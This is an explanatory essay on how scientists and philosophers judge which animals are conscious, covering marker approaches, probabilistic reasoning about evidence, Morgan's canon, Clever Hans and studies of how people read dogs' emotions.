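A list of behaviours cannot explain why an animal with a tiny brain would have experiences. Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, try to explain this with a theory of how brains choose actions. Their main example is a foraging bee, who has to choose between nectar and pollen, save enough energy for the flight home and avoid predators. Her work is useful only if she gets back to the hive. She also has to work out which changes in her view come from the world and which come from her own movement.

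Klein and Barron argue that her brain handles all this by combining what she senses, the state of her body and what she has learned about the value of things in one framework. It then estimates how well each possible action would serve each of her needs. They call this system a phenomenal interface. In insects they locate it in two connected regions, the central complex, which helps the insect hold a course, and the mushroom bodies, which store what the insect has learned about good and bad things. They think such a system gives an animal the basis of a point of view, because it represents the world "from here" and makes some things attractive and others aversive.

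A robot vacuum cleaner also maps its surroundings, keeps track of its own position and moves towards goals. Klein and Barron don't think this makes it conscious, because they judge a system by how it solves the problem. They apply the same test to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode worm with 302 neurons. The worm loses interest in food once it has eaten, as a bee might, but it seems to do this through separate drives that inhibit one another rather than through a common framework.

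This is a good reason to look inside an animal before crediting it with experience, but it is weaker as a theory of what experience is. Klein and Barron acknowledge that they assume activity in certain kinds of brain structure is enough for consciousness. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept everything else they say about bees and still think bees feel nothing. They also leave open how similar two mechanisms have to be. A loose standard might include some machines, while a strict one might include only mammals.

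In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) rejects the earlier claim that behaviour alone could never separate animals with experiences from those without. He thinks the right mental abilities, as shown in behaviour, can be evidence of experience even when we know little about the animal's brain. The two views are compatible in practice, since finding out how an animal does something is one of the best ways to rule out a simpler explanation of its behaviour.

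### Starting from a theory

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed working out a theory of human consciousness first and then checking which animals fit it. This is difficult because there are too many theories to choose from. The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots* cites a selective 2022 review that listed 22 theories based on neurobiology alone, and these differ on which creatures can be conscious.

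Three well-known theories of consciousness imply very different markers of experience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems such as those for memory, planning and speech. Its supporters look for working memory, attention, the integration of different senses, and "ignition", a sudden spread of activity across the brain. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in that state, so the natural marker is an ability to monitor one's own mind. In a reply to Klein and Barron about insects, Key (2016) argued similarly that a nervous system can have experiences only if some of its networks monitor what others are doing. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far the parts of a physical system form a unified whole. Its supporters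 therefore focus on the brain's structure and doubt that anything the brain does can be a marker.

Even one theory can give different answers depending on how broadly someone applies it. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* points out that supporters of all three theories treat the neocortex as essential. Integrated information theorists favour areas at the back, while workspace theorists favour the prefrontal cortex. Requiring a neocortex would exclude octopuses, which don't have one. Yet Birch notes that integrated information theory, taken as a general principle, implies that a photodiode, a simple light sensor, is conscious.

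Workspace theory has a similar problem. Birch grants that a healthy adult human with a complete workspace is conscious, and asks what happens as we take parts away. An animal that cannot talk lacks one of the systems that receive the workspace's broadcast, and an animal that also cannot think about other minds lacks two. The evidence for the theory comes from people who have all the parts, so it does not show how many an animal can be conscious without. Humphrey doesn't think a workspace is enough. He believes that many animals had one long before any of them had feelings, so finding a workspace in a fish would not persuade him that the fish has feelings.

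Theories with strong human evidence set such demanding conditions for consciousness that they reveal little about animals. Less demanding theories apply to more animals, but the human evidence for them is weaker. Birch calls this trade-off the dilemma of demandingness. For example, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued that the midbrain, an ancient region beneath the cortex, can support consciousness by itself. His evidence came largely from people born with severe damage to the cortex, whose carers described them recognising and responding to their families. But these patients could not report their experiences, and most had some cortex left. Blindsight also challenges his view, because patients report losing conscious sight even though their midbrains are intact.

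Branding, in *Can a marker approach exclude?*, compares the problem to studying wine-bottle openers. Someone who had only seen openers with a screw might conclude that every opener needs one, until a guest brought an opener that uses air pressure. Anyone can correct that mistake by trying the new opener on a bottle. We have no such test for consciousness. We would need a general theory to know which unfamiliar animals are conscious, but we couldn't build that theory without already knowing which of them are.

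One possible marker of consciousness is a brain response called the global effect. If a person hears three identical tones and then a different one, the brain shows a characteristic response about 300 milliseconds after the odd tone, even if the person is unconscious. Tristan Bekinschtein and his colleagues at Cambridge played that pattern several times and then broke it with four identical tones. The brain seems to respond to this break in the pattern only if the person is conscious. Researchers have since found the same response in newborns and perhaps in fetuses after 35 weeks, but it may not indicate consciousness in a developing brain as it does in an adult one. The essay in The Transmitter suggests revising theories and markers together until they fit each other as well as possible. That is sensible, but several combinations of theory and markers might fit equally well.

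### Starting from a resemblance to humans

People can tell that a friend is in pain without consulting a theory of consciousness, so Kristin Andrews, one of the three philosophers behind the marker method, begins with the features that make people see a mind in others, such as facial expressions and the way they move. Branding explains how her approach uses these "initial markers" to find others. In his invented case, facial expressions are the only initial marker, and only humans and other primates have the right kind. Researchers would look for something else that primates share and might settle on a prefrontal cortex, which would become a "derived marker". If all mammals turned out to have one, they would all become candidates for consciousness, and primates would be the stronger candidates because they have both markers.

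This method needs no finished theory, and it produces probabilities that researchers can keep revising. Its weakness is the starting sample. A computer program trained to recognise flowers only from yellow daffodils might reject a purple pansy, and people who learned to recognise minds from other people might overlook one in a spider. Andrews accepts this, and names fish, spiders, bees and whales as animals whose bodies are so unlike ours that we may miss the meaningful patterns in how they move.

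Resemblance can also mislead in the other direction. The philosopher Michael Tye argues that if an animal behaves as humans do when something hurts them, we should infer the same cause unless we have a reason not to. But Birch points out that a rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus even after experimenters disconnect it from the brain. Most of us would count the missing brain as a reason not to infer pain. Tye does not think a missing cortex is such a reason, and he bases this on the same patients as Merker. To decide which differences matter, we need at least some theory of what consciousness requires.

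### Starting from a minimal assumption

Birch tries to assume as little theory as possible. His facilitation hypothesis is that perceiving something consciously, rather than unconsciously, improves a cluster of an individual's mental abilities in relation to that thing. He does not say what consciousness is or where in the brain it happens, so supporters of rival theories can accept the hypothesis. But it rules out the view that conscious perception makes no difference to thought.

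Researchers need experiments on people to determine which abilities belong in the cluster, because people can say what they were aware of. Birch suggests three abilities, of which the best supported is trace conditioning, or learning to connect two events separated by a gap in time. Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone and, about a second later, blew a puff of air at one eye. People who noticed the connection learned to blink at the right moment, but those too distracted to notice it learned only when the tone and the puff overlapped. Other laboratories have repeated the main result, but they disagree about whether people can learn from overlapping events without awareness.

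Rapid reversal learning is the ability to adjust quickly when what a signal predicts changes. In an experiment by Eoin Travers, Chris Frith and Nicholas Shea, arrowheads on a screen predicted where a target would appear, then the researchers reversed the relationship. People who saw the arrowheads adjusted within blocks of 100 trials. When the researchers hid the arrowheads from awareness by quickly showing another image, people still tended to respond in the direction the arrows pointed, but they did not learn the new rule.

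The evidence is weakest for cross-modal learning, which connects different senses. The sight of a speaker's lips can change which speech sound people hear, but in one experiment this illusion disappeared when people weren't consciously aware of the lips. In a later study, though, people seemed to learn links between sights and sounds they had perceived only unconsciously. Birch suspects that some participants consciously heard a noise without recognising it as a word.

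Finding all three abilities in bees would not show that bees use consciousness for them. Birch proposes testing whether the abilities fail together. In people, masking a stimulus so that they are not aware of it seems to disable a particular set of abilities while leaving simpler ones intact. If masking disabled the same set in bees, that would suggest both that it had hidden the stimulus from their awareness and that the abilities had depended on conscious perception.

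This proposal is unusually good because researchers could test its prediction and find it false. But a mask might just make a stimulus harder to detect, and a weaker signal could disrupt difficult tasks before easy ones even in an animal that feels nothing. To rule this out, experimenters would need to show that dimming the stimulus without a mask does not have the same effect.

When Birch reviewed the research on bees, nobody had tested any of these abilities with masking. Honeybees had learned to connect a smell with sugar that arrived about five seconds later, but there was no sign that they had learned the length of the gap, as people do in Clark and Squire's version. Bumblebees could roughly time intervals of 6, 12 and 36 seconds between two sugar rewards. Both kinds of bee learned reversals in fewer than 100 trials. Bumblebees that had found food at scents arranged in a cross later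 preferred crosses they could only see. Birch thought the case was growing but did not yet side with either camp.

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka commit themselves to a definite list. They connect consciousness with what they call unlimited associative learning, a package of four abilities:

- learning about new combinations of stimuli, such as a particular sound, sight and smell together
- building long, open-ended chains of associations
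- learning to connect events separated in time, as in trace conditioning
- changing the value of something already learned, for example when a source of food becomes a source of danger.

They accept that a machine might learn this way without being conscious, but they think the full set of abilities is a compelling sign of experience in an animal that evolved with a nervous system. They believe it is probably present in vertebrates, arthropods (the group that includes insects and crustaceans) and cephalopods such as octopuses.

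Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt use one criterion for sentience in the broad sense and another for the narrow sense. They conclude that an animal experiences a unified image of the world if its brain combines point-by-point maps of its surroundings from several senses. They conclude that it also has good and bad feelings if it learns, in more than simple ways, from the results of its own actions to approach helpful things and avoid harmful ones. Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods meet both criteria, but roundworms and flatworms do not.

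Birch's hypothesis is the easiest of these to accept, but it will take the longest to yield an answer because the human research it depends on keeps changing. The others can be applied now, but their results will only convince people who accept their lists. Ginsburg and Jablonka reach the same three groups of animals as Feinberg and Mallatt, which is encouraging, but both pairs rely heavily on sophisticated learning. If animals can learn in these ways without feeling anything, both could be wrong for the same reason.

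### From markers to probabilities

An invented example shows how much finding a marker can change the probability that a species is conscious. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 species are conscious, and that a marker appears in 60% of the conscious species and 20% of the others. A species picked at random has a 0.30 probability of being conscious. The marker appears in 180 conscious species and 140 non-conscious ones, so if a researcher finds it in the chosen species, the probability rises to 180/320, or about 0.56.

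The general rule is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the marker if conscious ÷ chance of the marker if not conscious)*

The marker here is three times as common in conscious species as in others, so finding it triples the odds that a species is conscious, from 0.43 to 1.29. A second marker that is just as strong and independent of the first triples the odds again, to 3.86, which is a probability of 0.79.

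Two markers are "independent" here if, among conscious species, having one does not make the other more likely, and the same is true among non-conscious species. Real markers may well fail this condition. An animal with a good general learning system might pass two learning tests whether or not it feels anything.

Suppose the second marker still appears in 60% of all conscious species and 20% of all the others, but is concentrated in species that have the first. Of the species with the first marker, 80% of the conscious ones and 60% of the non-conscious ones also have the second. That leaves 144 conscious species and 84 non-conscious ones with both, so finding the second marker raises the probability of consciousness from 0.56 to only 0.63. If the two tests measured exactly the same ability, the second result would not change the probability.

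Whether this conflicts with Birch's advice to look for markers that occur together depends on why they occur together. Even markers that are independent in the sense used here occur together across species as a whole, because conscious species are more likely to have each of them. In the example, 43% of species with the first marker have the second, compared with 32% of all species. We would expect this kind of clustering if consciousness lay behind both markers. Clustering caused by a shared learning system is much weaker evidence, so a long list of markers can seem to be stronger evidence than it is if most of them reflect the same system.

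The result also depends on the starting probability. After finding one marker of this strength, a researcher who started at 0.05 would move to 0.14, and one who started at 0.50 would move to 0.75. They could therefore agree about what the experiment showed and still disagree about how likely the animal is to have experiences.

### When the marker is missing

Suppose that the researcher tests properly for the first marker and does not find it. The marker is missing from 120 of the 300 conscious species and 560 of the 700 others, so the probability that the animal is conscious falls from 0.30 to 120/680, or 0.18. If nobody has tested the animal, the probability stays at 0.30.

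On what Branding calls the "symmetry view", animals without enough markers are probably not conscious, while on the "asymmetry view", missing markers tell us nothing either way. Taken literally, the asymmetry view cannot be right about any marker that is more common in conscious animals, because animals without that marker are then less likely to be conscious than animals with it. Branding makes the same point about Covid tests, which Andrews had offered as a comparison. A negative result lowers the probability of infection even when it does not rule infection out.

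He prefers to compare markers to a metal detector that picks up gold but misses titanium. He suggests that the detector's silence is evidence only against the metals it can detect. But if the ground probably contains no gold, it is also slightly less likely to contain any metal.

The asymmetry view is right that the absence of a marker may be very weak evidence against consciousness. If a marker appears in 10% of conscious species and 1% of the others, finding it would raise the probability that a species is conscious from 0.30 to 0.81, but failing to find it would lower that probability only to 0.28. Human-like conversation may be a marker of this kind, since a dog's inability to discuss its feelings is hardly evidence that it has none.

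How much weight people give to a missing marker depends partly on how they choose markers. Those who start from a theory of human consciousness have reason to give it little, because other animals may achieve consciousness in a different way. So do those who start from resemblance to humans, because something as unlike us as a daffodil might still be sentient. Researchers who think they know what consciousness does are more willing to conclude that an animal lacks it, because they can test whether the animal does the same thing. Birch and several colleagues wrote in 2022 that if good research shows an animal to have only one of their indicators and to lack the rest, "sentience is unlikely".

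Branding questions this because a trait can do different jobs in different animals. Keratin forms the scales and claws of reptiles, but someone who studied only reptiles would not guess that it also forms hooves and fur. Likewise, consciousness might help people learn across a time gap but do something else for a snail. Branding concludes that none of the three ways of choosing markers can currently show that an animal is not conscious.

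This argument also weakens the positive evidence. If consciousness works so differently in snails that conscious ones would often fail our tests, passing might not mean much either. Suppose that among animals very unlike us, a marker appears in 25% of conscious species and 20% of the others. Finding it would raise the probability that a species is conscious from 0.30 to only 0.35, and not finding it would lower the probability to 0.29. Success can be strong evidence while failure is almost none only if unfeeling animals almost never have the marker. Learning to avoid harm does not meet that condition if a severed spinal cord can do it.

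Five missing markers like the original one would together lower the probability from 0.30 to about 0.01 if they were independent, but by much less if they all depended on one ability that the animal lacked.

### Assuming that every animal is conscious

In 2024 Andrews proposed that researchers assume all animals are conscious and focus on what kinds of experience each has, instead of following the traditional assumption that animals are unfeeling until proven otherwise.

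Quaid (2025), in *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, summarises Andrews's paper and reproduces a passage in which Andrews applies the UK review's criteria for pain to the nematode worm *C. elegans*. The worm has sensors for harmful stimuli and a brain that combines information from different regions. It has short-term and long-term memory and learns from taste, smell and temperature. Morphine changes how quickly it reacts to heat. Andrews concludes that by the review's rules there is "substantial evidence" that the worm is sentient, although scientists had long presumed that it was not. She also expects the list of markers to grow until it covers every animal. For example, the hormone oxytocin plays a part in human social bonding, and the worm has a related substance involved in learning and mating.

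Someone who finds it incredible that a worm with 302 neurons is sentient can instead conclude that the criteria are too easy to satisfy. Klein and Barron's view of the worm's separate drives gives this conclusion some support. Birch's group also had doubts about one item. A hungry worm will cross a noxious barrier to reach food, but they thought one reflex might merely be suppressing another. The worm is a reason to examine the markers more closely, but it doesn't show whether they are reliable.

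Andrews's main argument for treating every animal as conscious is that it would help science progress. If researchers study experience only in animals that resemble us, they will only ever have a theory of human-like consciousness. Assuming that all animals are conscious would give them a wider range of cases to compare and might break the circle that Branding describes. In *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, a post about a 2024 statement she helped to organise, Andrews accepts that research may eventually find that some animals have no experiences, but argues that nobody can establish this without investigating it.

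This works only if the assumption stays open to revision. In the arithmetic above, someone who starts with a probability of exactly 1 will end with 1 whatever the experiments show. Asking *how* sponges are conscious also seems unlikely to reveal that they aren't, unless someone has said in advance which results would count against the assumption.

Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, addresses part of this problem by separating two kinds of assumption. An "actual hypothesis" is what a scientist thinks the evidence supports, while a "working hypothesis" is what a scientist adopts because it leads to good research. Someone could design experiments as if all animals were conscious and still think it improbable that sponges are. For the actual hypothesis, Sebo prefers probabilities to a yes or no. For beings that seem relevantly similar to confirmed cases, he suggests a starting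 probability somewhere between 25% and 75%, or a range as wide as 10% to 90%.

Sebo likes Andrews's proposal as a working hypothesis but sees two problems. People easily forget that they adopted an assumption to stimulate research, and may start to treat it as a finding. "Animal" may also be the wrong category, since sponges are animals but have no neurons. One could instead assume that everything with a nervous system is conscious, or everything with complex cognition, or every living thing. If consciousness depends on neurons, starting with nervous systems would be better than starting with animals, as Andrews does.

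The traditional assumption that animals are not conscious has the same weakness in reverse, since a scientist who makes it is also choosing a starting probability, usually one close to zero. For most animals, a reasonable starting point is probably somewhere in the middle. Starting there makes it clearer how much of a conclusion came from the experiments and how much was assumed beforehand.

### Perhaps some cases have no answer

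One reader of Quaid's summary wanted Andrews to go further and drop the question of which animals are conscious. On this view, scientists can describe how an animal's mental life works and how much it resembles a human one, but there is no further fact about whether it is conscious.

Some philosophers have argued for a modest version of this view, that consciousness has borderline cases, as baldness does. Perhaps some animals are in a grey area between feeling something and feeling nothing. Walter Veit and Bryce Huebner also question whether there is a clear line between sentient and non-sentient animals.

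Many people find it hard to accept that experience could have borderline cases. A very faint pain is still a pain, so it is not a borderline case, and it is difficult to imagine what would be. Defenders of borderline cases, including David Papineau and Eric Schwitzgebel, mostly admit that the idea is counterintuitive, but they think it is even stranger that at some moment in evolution a parent felt nothing and its offspring felt something. They have a point, since biological traits usually appear gradually, but our inability to imagine a halfway state and our dislike of sudden beginnings are both weak evidence.

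Peter Carruthers has a more radical argument, and Papineau has defended a related view. According to Carruthers, people form the concept of phenomenal consciousness by attending to their own experiences, such as seeing a red sunset or smelling rotten eggs, and thinking of "that sort of state". If these experiences are just brain processes, the thought may refer to a family of processes that always occur together in humans. Other animals have only some of these processes. Asking whether their states are of "that sort" would then be like asking whether a stool with a very low back is a chair, which we might be unable to answer even if we knew everything about the stool.

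Carruthers draws this conclusion about nonhuman animals in general, assuming that global workspace theory is a complete account of human consciousness. Birch doubts both that the theory is complete and that the conclusion would follow if it were. His research programme also suggests a partial test of Carruthers's view. If the same set of abilities switched on and off together in people, bees and octopuses, "that sort of state" would seem to pick out one thing after all, whereas Carruthers's family of processes would be more plausible if the abilities occurred in every possible combination.

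Some philosophers, known as strong illusionists, hold that not even humans have phenomenal consciousness, only a persistent tendency to believe that they have it. Leonard Dung has argued that even if they are right, scientists could still ask which animals have the states that people mistake for phenomenal consciousness, and would probably run much the same experiments.

Indeterminacy is most plausible for animals such as snails, which may share only a few of the relevant processes with us. It is much harder to believe for monkeys, which share so many of these processes that their case could be indeterminate only if something they lack, such as speech, were part of what makes a state conscious. Babies cannot speak either, and few people think there is no fact about whether a crying baby feels anything.

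## Avoiding false human analogies

The search for markers usually starts from people, so a bad comparison between humans and animals can undermine every later conclusion. Such a comparison is usually called anthropomorphism, but people use the word for three different things, only one of which is a mistake by definition.

A keeper who writes that a chimpanzee was "angry" is using a human word for an animal's state, perhaps as the shortest way to say that its hair stood on end and it charged at a rival. A scientist reasons from humans to animals when arguing that rats probably feel pain because their nerves and brains handle injury much as ours do. Such arguments may be good or bad, but without them we could say very little about animal experience. An owner who says the dog tore up a cushion for revenge, when it had panicked at being left alone, is attributing a motive the dog didn't have.

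The term "anthropomorphism" is clearest when reserved for the mistake of crediting an animal with a human-like mental state that the evidence does not support. Technical language does not prevent this mistake. A scientist who writes "post-transgression submissive display" avoids the word "guilt" but still assumes that the display is related to the transgression.

### Morgan's two steps and his rule

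Conwy Lloyd Morgan thought we have to reason from humans to animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called his method "double inductive" because it takes two inferences. I notice that I shout when I am angry, so I infer that a stranger who shouts is angry too. Then I extend the inference to other species and conclude that a snarling dog is angry. Both inferences depend on how well I know myself, so if I am wrong about why I shout, I will probably be wrong about the stranger and the dog.

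Morgan worried that people would overestimate animals' minds. He meant his canon, the rule against explaining behavior by a higher mental faculty when a lower one will do, to correct for this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reproduces his picture of his dog opening a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog had first lifted the latch by accident and learned from getting out, though a passer-by might have thought it understood latches.

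"Higher" and "lower" are hard to define. Morgan had in mind a scale of psychological evolution, but biologists no longer rank living species on a ladder with humans at the top. "Lower" could mean simpler, more widespread among animals, or based on learning by association rather than reasoning, and a process can be lower in one of these senses but not in another. A 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists suggests that they don't understand the canon as favouring association over reasoning, although critics often assume that scientists use it that way.

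Morgan warned that a simple explanation need not be true, yet many people take his canon as a rule in favour of simple explanations. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, calls this reading a misrepresentation that began within a few years of the canon's publication. The simplest explanation of how the dog opened the gate might well be that it understood latches, since that is how we would explain a person opening it.

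Which explanation is simplest also depends on what we count. Suppose that chimpanzees and humans behave the same way when solving a puzzle, and we know that the humans do it by understanding causes. If we count mental processes, it is simpler to say that the chimpanzees use association alone. If we count evolutionary changes, it may be simpler to say that both species inherited an understanding of causes from a common ancestor than that they came to behave alike by separate routes. The philosopher Elliott Sober has made this argument against Morgan's canon. The argument helps most with our close relatives and hardly at all with animals as distant from us as octopuses.

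According to Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Morgan based his rule not on simplicity but on the assumptions that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. In the gate example, if dogs evolved an understanding of latches on top of trial-and-error learning, that understanding should let them do something useful that trial and error does not. If we look hard and find no such thing, we have some reason to doubt that they understand latches.

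Clatterbuck and Sober think this argument is much better than philosophers have generally thought, though they don't go as far as defending the canon itself. The argument requires good knowledge of everything the animal can do, which one trick with a gate doesn't provide. A higher faculty might also be useful because it performs an existing task faster or more reliably, and that advantage would be easy to miss.

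Morgan's canon settles less about sentience than people think. The psychologist Margaret Floy Washburn, who endorsed it in 1908, read it as a reason to attribute simple conscious states to animals rather than complex ones, but not as a reason to deny that animals are conscious. On her reading, we should say that a cowering dog is frightened before we say that it is ashamed. But fear is still a bad experience, so attributing fear rather than shame to the dog does not make it matter less.

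### Two ways to be wrong

Statistics students learn that a false positive is usually worse than a false negative. In animal research, a false positive is crediting an animal with an ability it lacks, and a false negative is denying an ability it has. Sober argues that always preferring false negatives is also a bias.

The preference can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 species have some ability. Researchers with a strict standard recognise it in 20 of them and wrongly credit one other species, so they make 30 false denials and one false attribution. With a looser standard, they recognise it in 45 and wrongly credit 10 others, so they make five false denials and 10 false attributions. The strict standard avoids nine false attributions but adds 25 false denials, so it is better only if a false attribution is more than about 2.8 times as bad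 as a false denial.

How much harm it does to wrongly deny that an animal has an ability depends on what people do with the answer. A mistake about counting may leave a small error in a textbook, while a mistake about pain may lead vets to operate without anaesthetic.

A researcher can also decline to credit an animal with an ability without denying that it has one. Saying that we have no good evidence that dogs feel guilt is a more modest claim than saying that they don't feel it, which needs evidence of its own. Morgan's canon makes it easy to slide from the first claim to the second, which may be part of why it has so many critics. Fitzpatrick observes in *Against Morgan's Canon* that it has kept a significant hold on the field despite them.

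### The horse that watched its questioners

In 1904 a horse called Hans was famous in Berlin for answering questions by tapping his foot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed that Hans could do arithmetic, read, tell the time and recognise musical notes. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse.

Pfungst compared questions that somebody present could answer with questions that nobody present could. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. According to the results quoted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020), Hans was right in three of 31 tests, but in 29 of 31 when they repeated each test with the sum known to the questioners. Across all the subjects Hans supposedly knew, Pfungst's *Clever Hans* reported 90–100% correct answers when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when the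 questioner did not.

Hans was evidently getting the answers from people, and Pfungst used large blinders to find out how. In 35 tests Hans certainly could not see the questioner, and he got two right. In another 56 tests he wore the same blinders but could see the questioner, and he got 89% right, so the discomfort of wearing blinders could not explain his failures. Pfungst set aside 11 more tests in which Hans strained to see around the blinders, because nobody could be sure whether he had succeeded.

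He had good reason to set these doubtful tests aside, because counting them could make Hans seem to need no visual help. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, 39 of 108 tests were doubtful in this way, and Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as tests in which the horse could not see, which raised Hans's score on "unseen" questions to about half.

The signal was a tiny movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned slightly forward to watch Hans's foot, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing it. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by controlling the signal himself. He could make Hans give any answer by moving deliberately, and make him fail by keeping still.

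Von Osten's theory was that Hans could hear questions that people only spoke in their heads. In 20 trials he blocked the sound, for example with ear-muffs, and Hans got 95% of the answers wrong. In 28 trials he left a way for the sound to get through, and Hans got every answer right. These clear-cut results are worthless as evidence because von Osten knew what he expected each time, and his head presumably moved accordingly. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans got some answers right even when he supposedly could not hear. He did just as well when Pfungst did not think the question at all.

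Pfungst's explanation was the lower one in Morgan's sense, but he won the argument by finding a situation in which the two explanations predicted different answers. Hans noticed movements that people watching closely failed to see, so the experiments did not show that he was stupid. They also provide no evidence about whether he enjoyed the attention.

### What people see in a dog

Many owners are sure that their dog knows when it has done wrong, because it lowers its head and looks away. *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (Horowitz, 2009) tested this with 14 dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Horowitz varied whether the dog had a chance to disobey and what the owner believed it had done.

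In Horowitz's experiment, dogs that had eaten a forbidden treat looked no guiltier than dogs that had not. Dogs looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and the effect was strongest in dogs that had obeyed. So the guilty look seems to be a response to the owner and weak evidence of disobedience. The experiment leaves open whether dogs ever feel guilt, because a dog might feel it and show it differently or not at all, but it does take away the evidence that most people rely on.

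In a 2012 study by Julie Hecht and two colleagues, owners could not tell from their own dog's greeting alone whether it had eaten forbidden food while they were out.

Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne of Arizona State University looked at simpler emotions. Molinaro filmed her father's dog Oliver, a 14-year-old pointer-beagle mix, in situations he presumably liked, such as play and praise, and in others he presumably did not, such as a scolding or the presence of a cat. Science News' *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong* reports that students' average ratings of the clips distinguished the good situations from the bad when the surroundings were visible, but not when everything except the dog was blacked out.

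In a second experiment, Molinaro and Wynne edited scenes so that Oliver seemed to be reacting to something other than what had caused his reaction. ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) reports that people said he was agitated when he seemed to be reacting to a vacuum cleaner, but happy and calm when the same movements seemed to be a reaction to his leash. Science News gives 400 and 513 participants for the two experiments, while BBC Science Focus' *Think you understand your dog?* gives 383 and 485, perhaps because the researchers excluded some people.

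The experiments used only one dog, Oliver. The dog researcher Zsófia Virányi told Science News that they show how well people can read this dog in these situations, and that floppy-eared dogs like him are harder to read than dogs with pointed, mobile ears. Nobody measured what Oliver felt, so Molinaro and Wynne had to judge his mood from the situation, as their participants did, and assume that he disliked the vacuum cleaner. Judging mood this way is often sensible, because most dogs probably do like walks, but it goes wrong when the situation is misleading, for instance when a dog is in pain and nothing in the room explains it.

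People also did not know how they were judging the dogs' emotions. Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals* reports that most participants said they had based their ratings on the dog's behaviour, when they had actually relied on the situation. Participants with more experience of dogs were less likely to recognise a negative state.

People in a better mood also rated Oliver as happier, which suggests that they were projecting their own feelings. But Molinaro and Wynne (2025) did not find this pattern in *Paw-spective shift* when they deliberately changed people's moods. They used three dogs and two groups of 300 students. In one experiment, they showed the students cheerful, neutral or upsetting pictures without animals. The pictures changed the students' moods but not their ratings of the dogs.

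The other experiment used pictures of dogs, and students who had seen the happy ones rated the filmed dogs as slightly sadder. The pictures accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ratings. Perhaps an ordinary dog looks sad after a series of happy ones, though Molinaro and Wynne did not find an explanation that satisfied them. The idea that happy people see dogs as happier therefore has weaker support than the effect of context.

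Trained observers may do better. *An adapted qualitative behavioural assessment of dogs facial expressions* reports that 22 behaviourists described dogs' faces in ten videos, five of fear and five of frustration, without knowing which was which. Their descriptions mostly separated the two groups. The study used only ten videos and relied on specialists, but it suggests that dogs' faces carry some information about their emotions.

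Another approach avoids reading faces. Molinaro, Smith and Crawford-Paz Soldán (2025), in *Modifying the attention bias test to assess the emotional state of dogs*, had owners put their dogs into a good, neutral or bad state, then showed each dog a mildly threatening object, a fan with coloured streamers. The dogs' states affected how they behaved towards it. This test still depends on a human analogy, since anxious people also pay more attention to threats, but anyone can check the analogy against the dog's behaviour.

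### Denying too much

If people simply projected themselves onto animals, we would expect them to think animals' minds are like their own. For *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17 and 190 adults in 33 communities. They asked whether animals have thoughts and whether they have feelings, and then asked anyone who said yes whether these were like a human's.

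From the answers, Neldner and colleagues estimated how a child of average age in the sample, just under 11, would respond:

| Question | Thoughts | Feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of saying that animals have them | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| If so, probability of saying they are like a human's | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| If so, probability of saying they are partly like a human's | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| If so, probability of saying they are different | 0.78 | 0.17 |

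Adults in every community were also very likely to say that animals have both. In almost every community, few people believed that animals have human-like thoughts, but children in one rural community in the Republic of the Congo and another in Colombia were more likely to say that animals' thoughts are the same as ours than different.

These facts about people do not tell us what animals think. The interviewers also asked about "animals" in general, so one child may have had a dog in mind and another an ant. But the answers make it hard to believe that people always err in the same direction. Dacey similarly argues in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias* that our intuitive habit of reading animals as if they were people sometimes leads us to underestimate them. He thinks we should control this habit as we would a social prejudice, by studying when it misleads us. He rejects Morgan's canon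 as the cure, and he is right to do so if the canon pushes every judgement the same way.

The primatologist Frans de Waal called the opposite error anthropodenial, the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that have them. When two chimpanzees put their lips together after a fight, a cautious scientist may record "mouth-to-mouth contact" where de Waal would write "kiss". He argued that when closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, their mental processes are probably similar too. This is Sober's point about counting evolutionary changes, and it is a good reason to take a chimpanzee's kiss seriously. Like Sober's, the argument is weaker for distant relatives of humans, so it gives little reason to see affection when two crabs touch claws.

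People can also have a motive to deny animals' mental capacities. Neldner and colleagues cite earlier research in which meat-eaters were more likely to deny that cows, pigs and chickens have complex emotions and thoughts. If some of that denial comes from a wish to feel less guilty, it will be strongest for the animals we harm most.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner points out that people also underrate animals in a subtler way, by comparing them with an inflated picture of human thought. Suppose a chimpanzee takes food only when a dominant rival is facing away. A critic may say that the chimpanzee doesn't understand what its rival sees, because it is only using the direction of the rival's head. But people also work out what others can see from the direction of their heads and eyes, so using such cues doesn't show that the chimpanzee lacks understanding.

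The studies of Hans and Oliver support Buckner. Hans's questioners did not know that they were moving their heads, and the students who rated Oliver gave a mistaken account of how they had judged him. Morgan's method starts with what we learn by looking into our own minds, and these people had misread theirs. To compare humans and animals fairly, researchers would give both the same task, under conditions as similar as possible, and judge both by what they do.

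### The sceptics

The same facts also support scepticism about animal consciousness. If people do so much without knowing it, similar behaviour in an animal is weaker evidence that the animal feels anything.

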